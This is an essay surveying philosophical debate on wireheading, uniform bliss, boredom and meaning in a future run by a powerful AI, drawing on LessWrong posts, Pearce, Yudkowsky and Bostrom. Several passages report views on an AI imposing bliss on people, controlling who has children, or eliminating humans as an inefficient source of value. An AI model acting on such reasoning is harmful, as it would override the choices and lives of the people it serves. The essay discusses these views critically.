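1. Exploring and creating are good only because of how they feel.
2. An AI that can rewire brains could produce those feelings directly.
3. This would take fewer resources than giving people real things to explore and create.
4. Resources are finite, and more enjoyment is better than less, whoever has it.
5. So the AI should produce enjoyment directly, in as many minds as it can support.

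The AI has a reason to give every mind the same blissful experience if that experience yields the most enjoyment for the resources it uses. The contributor allowed that it could feel like exploring or creating rather than a crude pleasure, as long as the AI produced the feeling directly.

### Feelings and wants

Many readers replied that they valued exploration itself. One reader who favoured wireheading did not believe them. He argued that people know they value discovery only because their brains respond with a "yay" when they think about it, and he asked why we shouldn't make the brain produce that response all the time.

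Another reader answered with the example of someone about to fall off a cliff. A bystander wants to pull them back, and could satisfy this desire either by doing so or by altering his own brain to believe that he had. The choice obviously matters to the person on the cliff. It also matters to the bystander if he wants to save them, rather than just feel that he has.

The same reader conceded, however, that wireheading would be acceptable in a world where everything worth doing would get done just as well without their help. A friendly AI might create such a world.

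Another LessWrong contributor collected the arguments against wireheading, found none of them convincing, and asked critics how they knew they valued anything except feelings. If the contributor got something they wanted and it brought no reward, they would naturally conclude that they had predicted wrongly, not that the thing was valuable for its own sake. The contributor suggested that critics might be confusing a good feeling about an imagined world with caring about that world.

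One reply used the example of a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it can either make 10 paperclips or edit its own memory so that it believes a million exist. It judges both options by what it believes now, and predicts that the first will produce 10 new paperclips and the second none. So it makes the paperclips. This shows that an agent can care about the world and not just about its own beliefs or feelings, though it doesn't prove that people work the same way.

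Another reader copied the contributor's post, replaced bliss with torture, and asked for a reason to avoid it. A hedonist would say that torture feels terrible, but could give no further reason why that matters. Critics of wireheading likewise can give no further reason for wanting real discoveries, because justification has to stop somewhere in every theory of value.

Hedonists can reply that their stopping point is better. Someone in agony can hardly be wrong that the agony feels bad, whereas people are often wrong about what is worth wanting. Sotala's case of a man rewired to want excruciating pain is a strong objection to the view that things are good because people want them. But an objective-list theorist can accept that objection and still think that knowledge and friendship are good.

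In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, Jeff Kaufman tests hedonism and preference satisfaction on difficult cases. An adult who went only by a small child's preferences would hand over a burning coal if the child insisted on having it. A hedonist avoids that mistake but has trouble objecting to a government that wires people's brains for happiness against their will, since years of happiness might outweigh their objections. Kaufman finds this repellent but thinks his repulsion might be the mistake. He still thinks happiness comes closer than preferences to explaining his judgements.

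The example of the child who wants a hot coal is weaker evidence for hedonism than it seems, because the child would not want the coal if they knew how much it would burn. Kaufman's example of heavy drinking during pregnancy is harder to explain in terms of preferences. A fetus has no preferences yet, but the drinking may still harm the child it becomes. A preference theorist can count what the child will want later, but must then explain why what someone wants after being wireheaded by force should not count too.

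Even if only feelings matter, the case for uniform bliss depends on pleasure being the only feeling that matters. Besser claims that interest is valuable in its own right, which would support a varied life on the basis of experience alone.

### Who gets the extra enjoyment?

Suppose an AI has a million units of resources to spend on 10,000 people. A varied and happy life takes 100 units of resources and contains 80 units of enjoyment, while a mind in uniform bliss takes 1 unit of resources and contains 100 units of enjoyment. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how uniform bliss could produce more enjoyment with fewer resources.

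| Plan | Minds | Total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Varied bliss for the 10,000 people | 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Uniform bliss for the same people | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Uniform bliss for as many minds as possible | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The people who already exist gain 200,000, and the other 99 million goes to minds that the AI would have to create. So the argument is mostly for making more minds rather than making existing people happier, and an AI whose task was to look after existing people could ignore most of it. If it had enough resources for all of them, choosing variety would only mean that each life scored 80 instead of 100.

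Some people think creating happy minds is very important. Kaufman thought a future with vastly more than 10 billion happy people would be much better than one with only 10 billion, though none of the extra people exist yet. One commenter on the 2010 post argued that this also holds under preference theory, since it is hard to imagine a creature that would rather not exist than live in amazing pleasure. Wei Dai asked how much weight an AI should give to the preferences of creatures that don't exist, and nobody had a clear answer.

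Other readers pointed out that the conclusion depends on adding up enjoyment. An AI that maximised average enjoyment might create one ecstatic being and nobody else. One reader accepted that an AI maximising total enjoyment might not keep humans, and said the AI should eliminate them if they turned out to be an inefficient way of producing value.

An AI with the resources of many galaxies would gain very little by replacing existing people's varied lives with uniform bliss. Suppose it has a trillion units of resources instead of a million. Keeping the 10,000 people in varied bliss still takes a million units, so the AI gives up only about a millionth of the enjoyment it could produce. A strict maximiser of enjoyment would refuse to give up even that much. But anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism would have a good reason to let existing people keep their varied lives, even if the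 rest of the universe's resources were used for uniform bliss.

The claim that uniform bliss would take few resources is also a guess. A mind that can feel the joy of discovery may need most of the machinery required to discover something. One reader of the 2010 post wondered whether a mind that never learned anything would be conscious, because people sometimes can't remember driving along a dull road. Forgetting an experience is different from never having had it, but nobody knows how much a mind must change to stay conscious. If some change is necessary, the AI would have a reason to provide only the minimum.

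Identical minds present another problem. In *Answer to Job* (2015), a short story by Scott Alexander, Job asks God why he didn't make this universe perfectly happy. God replies that he has already made a perfectly happy universe, and that an exact copy would add nobody to it because two minds that carry out the same computation are one person. He therefore made other universes that differed in details such as the shape of the sun.

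If this theory is right, a trillion identical minds in bliss count as one, so an AI that makes them wastes nearly all its resources. It would do better to make the minds different, but it could do that by giving some of them spherical suns and others cubic ones, and each life could still stay the same from start to finish. If repeated moments also count only once, a thousand years of unchanging bliss are worth no more than the first moment.

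Hedonists don't have to accept the theory, and it has a strange consequence for suffering. It implies that if two people were in exactly the same agony, relieving one of them would achieve nothing, because the agony would still exist once. Most people would think relieving one person halved the problem.

### Editing out boredom

The six-day example, in which an AI removed a woman's boredom and sent her hiking every day, was meant as a warning, but *Utopic Nightmares*, a LessWrong essay, presents a similar change as an improvement. Boredom was useful to our ancestors and still drives scientific progress. The essay proposes that people could edit boredom out of their minds, or choose when to feel it, once new technology can hardly make them any happier.

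The essay then argues that a perfect upbringing would make everyone the same. If one set of genes is best, it seems fair to give it to every child, along with the best possible care, and genes and upbringing form people's personalities, interests and skills. The writer was horrified when this first occurred to them, during an argument about *Brave New World*, but decided not to trust the reaction because an intelligent person from the distant past would also be horrified by the present.

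A reader asked why there could be no harmless variation. The writer had assumed that two different kinds of people were unlikely to be exactly equally good, but conceded that people need not be identical if many kinds tied for best. Other readers said that people enjoy having friends who aren't copies of themselves, and that a varied population copes better with disease and other surprises. The writer answered that one could produce the enjoyment directly, and that a sufficiently advanced AI could handle the surprises.

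These answers deal with every reason for diversity except the claim that it is valuable for its own sake. The writer doubted that many people believe this, and suspected that people like diversity because it usually comes with other things they value. But the essay doesn't show that those who do believe it are wrong. One reader would rather die than take a drug that gave endless happiness but cut them off from reality, and saw living in an unchanging state as the same as death.

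*Against Against Boredom*, written in reply, uses a toy model to explain what might be wrong with removing boredom. An agent tries to keep its options open. *V* is the number of future states it can still reach, which is zero if it dies. What it feels at time *t* is

*R*(*t*) = Δ*V*(*t*) + *c*

Here Δ*V*(*t*) is the change in *V*, so the agent enjoys gaining options and dislikes losing them. The constant *c* is what the agent feels when nothing changes, which is bliss if *c* is positive and boredom if *c* is negative. The writer thinks *c* is well below zero in humans, because boredom pushes people away from a local best, a position that is better than everything near it but worse than something further off. Simulated annealing, a computer search method, similarly accepts some steps that make things worse in order to reach something better.

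In an example of the model, an agent can reach 100 future states. It can stay where it is, or take a step that reduces the number to 90 and then another that raises it to 150.

| What the agent does | Total feeling if *c* = 5 | Total feeling if *c* = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays for one step | 5 | −5 |
| Moves to 90 | −5 | −15 |
| Stays for two steps | 10 | −10 |
| Moves to 90, then to 150 | 60 | 40 |

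An agent that looks only one step ahead stays put in both columns, and one that looks two steps ahead moves in both. Boredom adds the same constant to every option, so it doesn't change what either agent does. It does affect an agent that works by trial and error, repeating what feels good and trying something else when it feels bad. With *c* at 5, that agent stays forever. With *c* at −5, it soon starts trying other options and may find the better position.

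People are partly like this agent, so boredom is useful to them. An AI that could plan far ahead would not need it. In the comments on *Utopic Nightmares*, its writer argued much the same, that people could leave the searching to an AI. Since the AI would control everything they felt, it could even make wherever they were feel as good as any place could.

Another reader objected that the best position keeps changing, as it did for the dinosaurs, so it is dangerous to stop looking. The AI could also watch for such dangers, but it would have to know what it was searching for. It could search for the most pleasant state without relying on human boredom, but if it searched for what people would value most, removing their boredom would remove useful evidence that they wanted something else.

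*Against Against Boredom* mainly objects that raising *c* improves an agent's feelings without improving its wellbeing. This assumes that wellbeing is *V*, the number of options. A hedonist would say that it is *R*, the feeling, in which case raising *c* helps the agent more than anything else could. *V* is also an odd measure of a good life, because a woman with a thousand careers open to her gets little out of them if she never starts one. *Against Against Boredom* also argues, more cautiously, that people should not remove boredom until they are sure they know why they have it. That is good advice for now, but it would no longer apply once an AI had worked out why.

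A third reader suggested letting people keep the ability to feel bored and filling the world with interesting things, just as people can avoid pain without losing the ability to feel it. This would suit anyone who wants varied bliss. A hedonist would object only if it meant less pleasure.

### Dingy rooms and lotus thrones

The same state can seem wonderful or degrading depending on how someone describes it. In *Wirehead Gods on Lotus Thrones* (2014), Alexander imagines descendants who can do anything, find everything too easy, and reprogram themselves to be deliriously happy. When he pictures them in dingy rooms, drugged and fed through their veins, he feels contempt. Then he pictures them as Buddhas on vast lotus thrones, aware of everything that happens in the universe and calmly joyful about all of it. He is "pretty okay" with that future, which surprises him because he seems to have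 changed little except the setting.

The contributor who collected the arguments against wireheading had a similar exchange. One opponent saw wireheading as a dictatorship of the unconscious mind. The contributor, who had a Buddhist background and had enjoyed deep meditation, had seen it from the start as freedom from suffering.

These reactions are a good reason to distrust the disgust people feel at the word "wireheading" and, equally, the appeal of a throne. But Alexander's scenarios differ in more than their settings. His Buddhas understand everything that happens in the universe, while the people in the dingy rooms use almost none of their knowledge. An objective-list theorist can prefer the Buddhas for that reason. The Buddhas' experience also changes as the universe does, so it is not strictly uniform bliss.

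A fairer comparison would put equally ignorant and happy minds in each place. Anyone who still preferred the throne would be reacting to the surroundings. In *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, Alexander treats safe wireheading as the worst case for a utopia, since people with nothing else to do would still have perfect bliss. That is a much better worst case than most futures have, even for someone who hopes for more.

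### Hedonists who want variety

Some of the best-known advocates of lifelong happiness don't recommend uniform bliss. The philosopher David Pearce has argued since 1995 for using biotechnology to abolish suffering. In his essay *Wirehead Hedonism*, he claims that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres never becomes boring, and attributes people's distaste for the idea to evolution. The Parkinson's patient who grew tired of the laughter his electrode caused suggests that the first claim is too strong for present technology. But Pearce doesn't want people stuck in "a wirehead rut". He expects happier people to find more things rewarding and to explore more, as animals do on drugs that raise dopamine.

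Pearce proposes a life of "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". On a scale where 0 is neutral and 10 is the best anyone feels today, our descendants might move between 20 and 30. Touching a hot stove could take someone from 30 down to 20, enough to make them pull their hand away, but they would still feel better than anyone does now. He compares this to lovemaking, which has better and worse moments but is pleasant throughout.

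In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview with William Joy, Pearce says that becoming happier in this way need not change anyone's values, relationships or preferences. He then admits that this is what he tells a conservative audience, and that he really expects life to change beyond recognition.

Gradients of wellbeing exist to carry information, so an AI that protected people from every injury would make them unnecessary. In *January* (2026), a collection of his posts, Pearce writes that uniform wellbeing would mean giving up feelings as signals, perhaps by leaving everything to AI that feels nothing. He calls this an option for the future, but a more radical one than his own.

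Pearce's ethics gives him little reason to rule out uniform bliss. He is a negative utilitarian, who thinks that preventing suffering is what matters morally. He warns that a classical utilitarian would have to let a superintelligence destroy even a blissful civilisation if it could turn the matter into something that produced more pleasure. His own view doesn't require this, but it also doesn't count a life at 30 as worse than a life at 20, or the reverse, because neither contains suffering. He says his version of the theory uses happiness to break ties, which would favour a constant 30. People's disappointment at losing variety would count against the change, unless the AI removed the disappointment too.

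In *Wireheading Done Right*, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute wants happiness to keep shifting between different kinds. He distinguishes fast euphoria, such as the excitement before a great event, from slow euphoria, such as the comfort of a hug, and spiritual euphoria, which concerns how someone sees life as a whole. Experiencing one kind would make a person temporarily less responsive to it and more responsive to another. His imagined wireheads, Link and Leona, work with intense energy in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax blissfully at night.

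Several of Gómez-Emilsson's reasons for cycling are practical. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing, so people on stimulants can repeat one task for many hours. Cycling would prevent such loops and keep people productive enough to compete with what he calls pure replicators, minds that don't care how they or anyone else feels and put all their resources into surviving and multiplying. An AI that looked after everyone could prevent the harm from loops and hold back the replicators, so these reasons would no longer apply. Gómez-Emilsson would rather avoid putting one system in complete control, but he accepts that if it happened, the system should at least seek good experiences and prevent bad ones.

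He also wants people to go on learning which experiences are possible, and this reason might hold for longer. If Pearce is right that digital computers can't be conscious, an AI would need conscious minds to find out how a new kind of bliss feels. But a few explorers could do that for everyone else. They would also have nothing left to look for once they found the best experience, like the AI that tried every cheesecake recipe and then ate the best one forever.

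Gómez-Emilsson's remaining reason is closer to a principle. He thinks people should be free to explore states of consciousness and judge for themselves which are most valuable, without anyone deciding in advance. That freedom would still have a point under an AI's protection, and imposing uniform bliss would end it. But the freedom doesn't guarantee variety, because a person could try many kinds of happiness and then ask to stay in one.

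## Could interest and meaning last when an AI can do everything?

Protecting the human wish for variety would achieve little if people soon ran out of interesting things to do. People might also have plenty left to do but see no point in doing it, because an AI could do all of it better. Running out of interesting things to do might take thousands of years, but people could lose their sense of purpose as soon as such an AI arrived.

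### Table legs and Rubik's Cubes

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Peer, a human mind running on a computer, has carved 162,329 table legs and longs to reach 200,000. His software gives him a new passion at random intervals. During earlier passions, he wrote more than 300 comic operas, proved new results in mathematics, and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky calls the passage horrifying. Yudkowsky could imagine carving one leg if it taught him something, but Peer's latest leg taught Peer nothing new.

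Peer finds his work fascinating, so his life feels interesting to him. Yudkowsky also wants people to learn, and learning uses up sources of fun. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, or that some arrangements are impossible to reach. Solving a second scrambled cube is still fun, but they learn less from it, and even with a four-dimensional version they would probably learn nothing as basic as they did from the first.

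This seems to imply that clever people run out of fun sooner, because they learn faster. Peer would then do best to make himself so stupid that every table leg was a new challenge. Yudkowsky answers that a chimpanzee can't enjoy a Rubik's Cube. As a mind grows, some problems become too easy for it, but it can also take on problems that used to be impossible and are now only very hard.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mind of size *N* has 100 × *N*² years' worth of interesting problems and spends 50 years at each size. It leaves 50 years' worth untouched at size 1, 350 at size 2 and 850 at size 3. It never runs out of problems, but it misses more of them at each size. Yudkowsky thinks having to move on so early would be a little sad, like leaving part of a video game before killing every monster.

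He can't rule out a limit on deep insights, after which only trivial truths would remain, such as 845 × 109 = 92,105. His best evidence against a limit is the Busy Beaver problem, which asks how long the simplest kinds of computer program can run before they stop. For programs with one to five internal states, the longest times are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. No single program can work out the whole series, which suggests there will always be behaviour that earlier discoveries don't explain.

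Yudkowsky admits that this is only suggestive, and that few people would want to spend eternity studying slightly larger programs. One of his readers found the thought of endlessly proving useless theorems more horrifying than endless orgasms. In an earlier essay, *Singularity Fun Theory*, he had argued that one inexhaustible kind of fun would be enough, and suggested that solving complex new problems could be it. The reader's reaction shows that an inexhaustible kind of fun also has to suit the person.

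### How much better must life keep getting?

People get used to improvements, so they might need life to keep getting better to keep enjoying it. In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), Yudkowsky estimates how long the universe could support this. Suppose the value of a life grows with the cube of the size of the brain, and a person wants it to rise by 2% a year. The brain must then grow by about 0.66% a year, which makes it ten times larger every 350 years. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the person reaches the limit after 80 × 350 = 28,000 years.

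The calculation starts from a brain made of one atom, but a human brain already has about 10²⁶ atoms. That leaves room for 54 more tenfold increases, or about 19,000 years. If ten billion people share the universe equally, each has about 15,000 years.

A person who could be satisfied with a fixed gain each year would last far longer. If the gain were always 2% of her starting level, then after 28,000 years her life would be 561 times as good and her brain only about eight times as large. But after the first thousand years, each gain would be less than 0.1% of what she already had. People tend to notice changes in proportion to what they already have, so she might stop noticing the gains.

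An AI could instead stop people from getting used to good things. Yudkowsky hesitates over this because it seems close to removing boredom. One reader replied that a bored person is tired of reading the same book every day, while someone who has got used to good things receives a new book every day and no longer feels glad. If so, an AI could leave boredom in place and let people enjoy each new book as much as the first. People would then need a steady supply of good books, which is much easier to provide than a life that improves by 2% every year.

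### Discoveries, tea and kaleidoscopes

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) considers a world in which technology has gone as far as it can and people can alter their own minds at will. In that world, people need never stop feeling interested, since an AI could make anyone fascinated by anything. Bostrom distinguishes this feeling from objective interest, which depends on whether people's lives contain anything that deserves their interest. He expects objective interest to peak around the invention of superintelligence and stay very high for perhaps a decade. It would then slowly fall below the level of even the dullest periods of history, because the most important discoveries would already have been made.

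He describes a similar decline within a single life. A toy xylophone offers a one-year-old more novelty than his lectures can offer a student, because the child has so little experience to compare it with.

But a person can still discover for herself what civilisation already knows. Bostrom suggests in Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later, like bottles of a rare champagne. Someone with a thousand great discoveries ahead of her could make one a year for a thousand years, or one a century for a hundred thousand years.

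A reader of *Complex Novelty* argued that once people can copy an insight directly into their brains, learning it the slow way means pretending that the fast way doesn't exist, and saw no true victory in that. Still, people enjoy crosswords even though the setter already knows the answers. The objection is stronger for a scientist who wants to be the first to know something, because rationing insights can't give her that.

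Other goods don't depend on discovery. Bostrom suggests, for example, that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. Most people don't drink tea to learn, so a cup can keep its value even if, as Yudkowsky would say, it teaches them nothing.

A small pleasure like tea gives people a reason to go on living after the great discoveries are over, but it is a weaker reason to want variety, because a defender of bliss could ask the AI to make one perfect cup last forever. For people as they are now, though, tea is pleasant partly because it comes after a walk or during a conversation. These activities can be repeated, so this kind of variety could last as long as the person does.

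Bostrom also compares a life that has stopped developing to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from fixed rules. By Yudkowsky's standard, this could be no better than repainting the same video game level, depending on the rules. A chess player can keep learning for decades under the same rules, but someone who understands a simple kaleidoscope has little to learn from its next pattern. An AI could therefore keep a life interesting within fixed limits, but only if the person can still learn from the new patterns.

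### Five defences against pointlessness

The other worry is that human effort could become unnecessary, even if nothing runs out. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work, and deep redundancy, in which almost any effort is unnecessary. Under deep redundancy, a person would not need to exercise or study, because tiny robots could keep her fit while she slept and an AI could edit knowledge into her brain.

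Even raising children might become hard to justify. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that if an AI were a perfect substitute for a parent, people who looked after their own children would be slightly harming them. Bostrom answers the general worry with five defences of a good life, most of which add to the earlier ones.

The first defence is **pleasure**. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom says it may be the most important single thing a future where AI can do everything has to offer, even if it is the least interesting to discuss. A person could walk through the woods with more joy than anyone has ever felt. But she could feel the same joy without the walk, so this defence supports uniform bliss as well as it supports a varied life.

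**Texture of experience** means that the pleasure has rich content, such as beauty, truth or goodness. Bostrom mentions a traditional picture of heaven, in which contemplating God fills people with love and happiness. An AI could give someone a great critic's taste and art better than anything humans have made. Rich content makes the experience much less like a drug, but it can still be passive, and a person could contemplate the same thing forever.

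The third defence is **activity for its own sake**. A retired man might walk his dog, read Jane Austen by the fire and play snooker, and hardly anyone would call his life a cheat. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* points to a weakness that Bostrom himself explores: many activities we think we value for themselves lose their appeal when they stop being useful. A woman may believe she cooks because she loves cooking, and can't easily find out otherwise until a machine makes meals her family prefers and she loses interest.

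**Artificial purpose** gives people something to aim for. A golfer wants to get a ball into eighteen holes by hitting it with a club. An AI that placed the ball in the hole for her would not achieve what she wants, so she has to do it herself. Climbers likewise value reaching the top of Everest on foot, although a helicopter would be easier.

Hammerton thinks some people will still be hurt by knowing that nobody needs their efforts. Golf is a good break from work that matters, but it may be a poor replacement for all of it. This is a bigger problem for people who want to be useful than for those who mainly want to be absorbed in something.

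**Social and cultural ties** can make a person's own effort necessary. Bostrom imagines that A wants B's wishes to come true, and B wants A to do something without help. If an AI did it for A, B's wish would not come true. Bostrom admits that the example is artificial, but versions of it are common. A bride who asks a friend to give a speech may be disappointed if he lets an AI write it, even if the speech is good.

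This works only if someone cares who does the thing. If B adopts the wish only to give A a purpose, A's task is again just a game, like golf. Existing relationships are a stronger source of purpose. A grown son who visits his mother is continuing a relationship that no robot could continue for him, even if she couldn't tell the difference. But if people came to prefer AI companions, fewer such relationships would form.

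Bostrom hopes that people would also notice quieter reasons for acting, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He suggests that urgent needs may be hiding these reasons from us, as the sun hides the stars during the day. This is possible, but nobody can yet tell how many such reasons there are.

Even if all five defences worked, a life might lack meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory is that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people could no longer do if their efforts made no difference. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against a loss of meaning, so we can't tell whether the pleasure would make up for the loss.

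In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hanson doubts that people in such a future would share the values Bostrom tries to satisfy. He notes that Bostrom's book has little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which mattered greatly to many people in the past. An AI that wanted to protect variety should therefore not treat Bostrom's list of values, or anyone else's from this century, as complete.

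### Sport and religion without suspense

Scott Alexander objects in *Book Review* that an AI could spoil even the activities it left to humans, because its complete knowledge would remove the suspense. He imagines a computer that can predict exactly how much weight anyone will be able to lift after any amount of training. Only a few people with the best genes could win, and the gold medal would go to whichever of them missed the fewest training sessions. If people had robot bodies, the winner might be whoever had the best one.

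Bostrom suggests religion as a purpose that no machine could take over, but it might lose its mystery too. If people became intelligent enough to work out which religion was true, they might all become atheists. Alexander thinks that going to church would feel like doing taxes if people found that one religion was true and knew precisely what each act of worship achieved.

The objection is strongest for contests that depend on little besides the body, such as weightlifting. Alexander himself expects that team games would still involve some luck, so the computer might give one side a 78.6% chance of winning. An AI that could calculate this could also match teams evenly, which would make the games more exciting than many are now.

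People could also ask the AI not to tell them its predictions, just as someone who has recorded a football match avoids hearing the score, although thousands of others know it. This would help less with religion, because a believer who refused to learn whether God exists might feel that her faith depended on avoiding the answer. Alexander also suggests places where people could live without the AI's help or knowledge.

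### Does an interesting world need suffering?

Some people suspect that an AI could keep life interesting only by letting people suffer. A 2026 LessWrong essay supports this partly by comparing four imaginary worlds.

| World | Who lives there | Happiness | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pod | 100,000 monks in permanent, blissful meditation | Very high | None |
| Pala, from Aldous Huxley's novel *Island* | A small, healthy society with art, ceremonies and rock climbing | High | High |
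| Muzak and Potatoes | Trillions of people whose dull lives are barely worth living | Just above zero | None |
| Galactic Westeros | Trillions of people in a galaxy of great houses, love, betrayal, war and slavery | Just above zero on average, but very unequal | Very high |

The third world comes from Derek Parfit, who pointed out that if we judge worlds by their total happiness, enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Most people find this conclusion repugnant. The essay's writer thinks they are mainly reacting to the monotony, and claims that most people would rather Galactic Westeros existed than the Pod, even if they would not want to live in Galactic Westeros.

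The writer cites no survey, and the comparison would be hard to interpret even if the claim were true. Suppose each monk has 100 units of happiness and each of three trillion people in Galactic Westeros has 0.01 on average. The Pod then contains 10 million units and Galactic Westeros 30 billion. A hedonist who adds up happiness would also choose Galactic Westeros, even if nothing interesting happened there. A fair test would give both worlds the same number of people and the same total happiness.

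The writer thinks only some suffering makes life richer. This kind, called "spice", includes the pain of hard exercise, the strain of starting a company, and can include even grief. The rest is "rot", which benefits nobody, as when a man slips, is left paralysed and dies alone in hospital two years later. The writer suggests that even rot may be necessary, because without it the category of meaningful suffering would not exist. Similarly, a poker player needs some hopeless hands for skill to be distinct from luck.

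This argument is weak. People might have less use for the word "meaningful" if no suffering were pointless, but a runner's training would mean as much to her as before. The poker example supports the other side, because a hopeless hand makes the game better without paralysing anyone.

The writer accepts a more serious objection, that those who suffer usually did not choose it. A reader can enjoy *All Quiet on the Western Front* without spending a day in the trenches, and a tourist can find a slum fascinating and fly home. People who want Galactic Westeros to exist but would not live there are in the same position. The writer considers the idea that all minds are really one, so that whoever enjoys the story also bears the suffering, but is unwilling to rely on it. The writer concludes that the real world has far too much suffering for whatever interest it adds.

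The writer also calls interest a luxury. As a lonely young man, he read *Brave New World* and found its comfortable, controlled society rather appealing, though Huxley meant it as a warning. People in pain want the pain to stop and would probably not be grateful to an AI for keeping their lives eventful.

*A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom* tries to quantify what a painless future would lose. It scores a life as a weighted sum of pleasure and meaning, and its figures imply weights of 0.4 for pleasure and 0.6 for meaning. Life today scores 0.58. In a future almost without pain, pleasure is 0.95 but meaning falls to 0.05, so the score is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41.

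The result depends on the assumption that meaning almost disappears when pain does. If meaning were 0.5 instead, the same future would score 0.68. It would score higher than life today as long as meaning stayed above about 0.33, so the calculation can't show that people need suffering.

Although fictional, Pala is better evidence on this point because life there is very interesting and involves very little suffering. It does involve difficulty, which people often confuse with suffering. As a child, Yudkowsky spent months on a Rubik's Cube that turned out to be unsolvable because someone had reassembled it incorrectly, and he remembers being only faintly annoyed.

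One reader of *Complex Novelty* argued that fun comes from overcoming adversity, so people with no natural challenges left would turn to violent conflict. Another replied that the conflict did not have to be any more violent than chess. A third, who designs games, said players mainly enjoy learning new skills, and that most games never put them in real danger.

Ending suffering would still remove some variety. The essay's writer objects to Pearce's plan for a life that varies only in how happy it is, because it would leave no room for tragedy or for new music like the blues. People would still have the old books and songs, but they might understand them less well if they had never lost anything. An AI could let people who wanted to understand them better choose to feel some sadness. This would preserve part of what the writer values without requiring anyone to endure poverty or war.

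## Should people be free to wirehead themselves?

An AI that never imposed bliss on anyone would still have to decide whether to give it to people who asked for it. Loosemore objected to forcing a dopamine drip on people but left this question open.

A LessWrong reader explored this question by imagining a series of friendly AIs and asking whether each one's behaviour showed that its programmers had made a mistake. One AI is instructed to respect people's free will but keep them from harming themselves, so it offers wireheading to anyone who has threatened suicide. Another offers it to everyone, along with an effective but unpleasant treatment for those who want to stop. In later versions, people who take the treatment can never return to wireheading, and people who are still wireheading are not allowed to pass on their genes, partly so that future humans will depend less on the AI's devices.

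An AI that controls who has children does much more than permit wireheading. An AI that offers wireheading to suicidal people is easier to justify, since they might otherwise die. But if people could wirehead themselves only by threatening suicide, other people who wanted to would have a reason to make that threat.

It is also unclear whether a suicidal person can consent. Henden's *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice* discusses a similar problem in medical research, where doctors need the consent of people addicted to heroin before giving them free heroin. The philosopher Louis Charland doubts that they can consent, because he thinks they can't resist the drug. Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu reply that many addicts quit without help. Henden thinks a choice is involuntary if people make it because they believe they have no other acceptable option. In his view, accepting an irresistibly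 good job offer is voluntary, but giving money to a robber is not, even if the robbery turns out to be a prank.

By Henden's test, a man who accepts wireheading because he can't imagine a bearable life without it has not chosen voluntarily. The AI should therefore treat his depression or pain before asking him again. If nothing else would keep him alive, temporary bliss would at least leave him able to change his mind later. A healthy person with a good life passes the test much more easily, so the AI needs a different reason to refuse them.

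### The case for letting people choose

A convinced hedonist and a woman who loves travel may each think the other is wasting their life. Imposing bliss on the traveller and denying it to the hedonist would both override a person's choice. The cases are not quite equal, because the traveller would lose nearly everything she values, while the hedonist could still have a very happy, varied life. By his own standards, though, centuries of slightly less happiness are a large loss.

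John Stuart Mill ranked some pleasures above others, but he didn't think this entitled anyone to choose for another adult. In *On Liberty* (1859), he gives the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. A woman who asks for permanent bliss knows what she will get and wants it, so Mill's reason for pulling the man back doesn't apply to her.

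A common compromise is to stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially involuntary, or just long enough to find out whether it is. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, attributes this view to the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Arneson warns that such tests tend to confuse voluntary choices with rational ones, so that anyone who acts against their own interests seems to be acting involuntarily. He adds that even an impulsive act can express someone's settled character. An AI that considered bliss a mistake could similarly treat every request for it as a sign of confusion.

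A patient has already asked his doctor for a mild form of wireheading. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man who had electrodes in his brain's reward system to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. While adjusting the device, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik asked him to rate his happiness from 1 to 10. He rated it 3 at 2 volts and 10 at 4 volts, and his anxiety disappeared at the higher setting. At 5 volts, the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety shot up. They agreed on 3 volts, but the next day the man asked to be a little happier for the coming weeks.

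Synofzik refused and told the patient that people should leave room for natural changes of mood. The man eventually stopped coming to his check-ups. Synofzik and two colleagues later wrote that raising happiness in this way is not necessarily unethical, but that nobody had shown it to be good for people and that it was expensive. The device and operation cost between $70,000 and $120,000. A friendly AI could gather the evidence and pay for the treatment. That would leave the advice about moods, which the patient had already heard and disagreed with.

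Synofzik could refuse without forbidding anything, because his patient was free to look for another doctor. If one AI controlled all the devices, its refusal would amount to a ban.

### Reasons to refuse

Some patients who could stimulate their own brains by pressing a button did so compulsively, though they hardly seemed to enjoy it. Their behavior shows how stimulation can undermine consent. It can't affect a person's first decision to try it, but it can affect every later decision to continue. This makes a permanent choice especially worrying, because nobody could rely on the wirehead to say that it had gone wrong.

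Mill made a related point when he argued that courts were right not to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself as a slave. We usually leave people's choices alone partly because their choices are evidence that they find what they chose at least bearable. A slave's staying is not evidence of this, because he can't leave. The comparison is imperfect, since a wirehead has no master and doesn't want to leave. But if the device makes him want to stay, his staying isn't evidence either.

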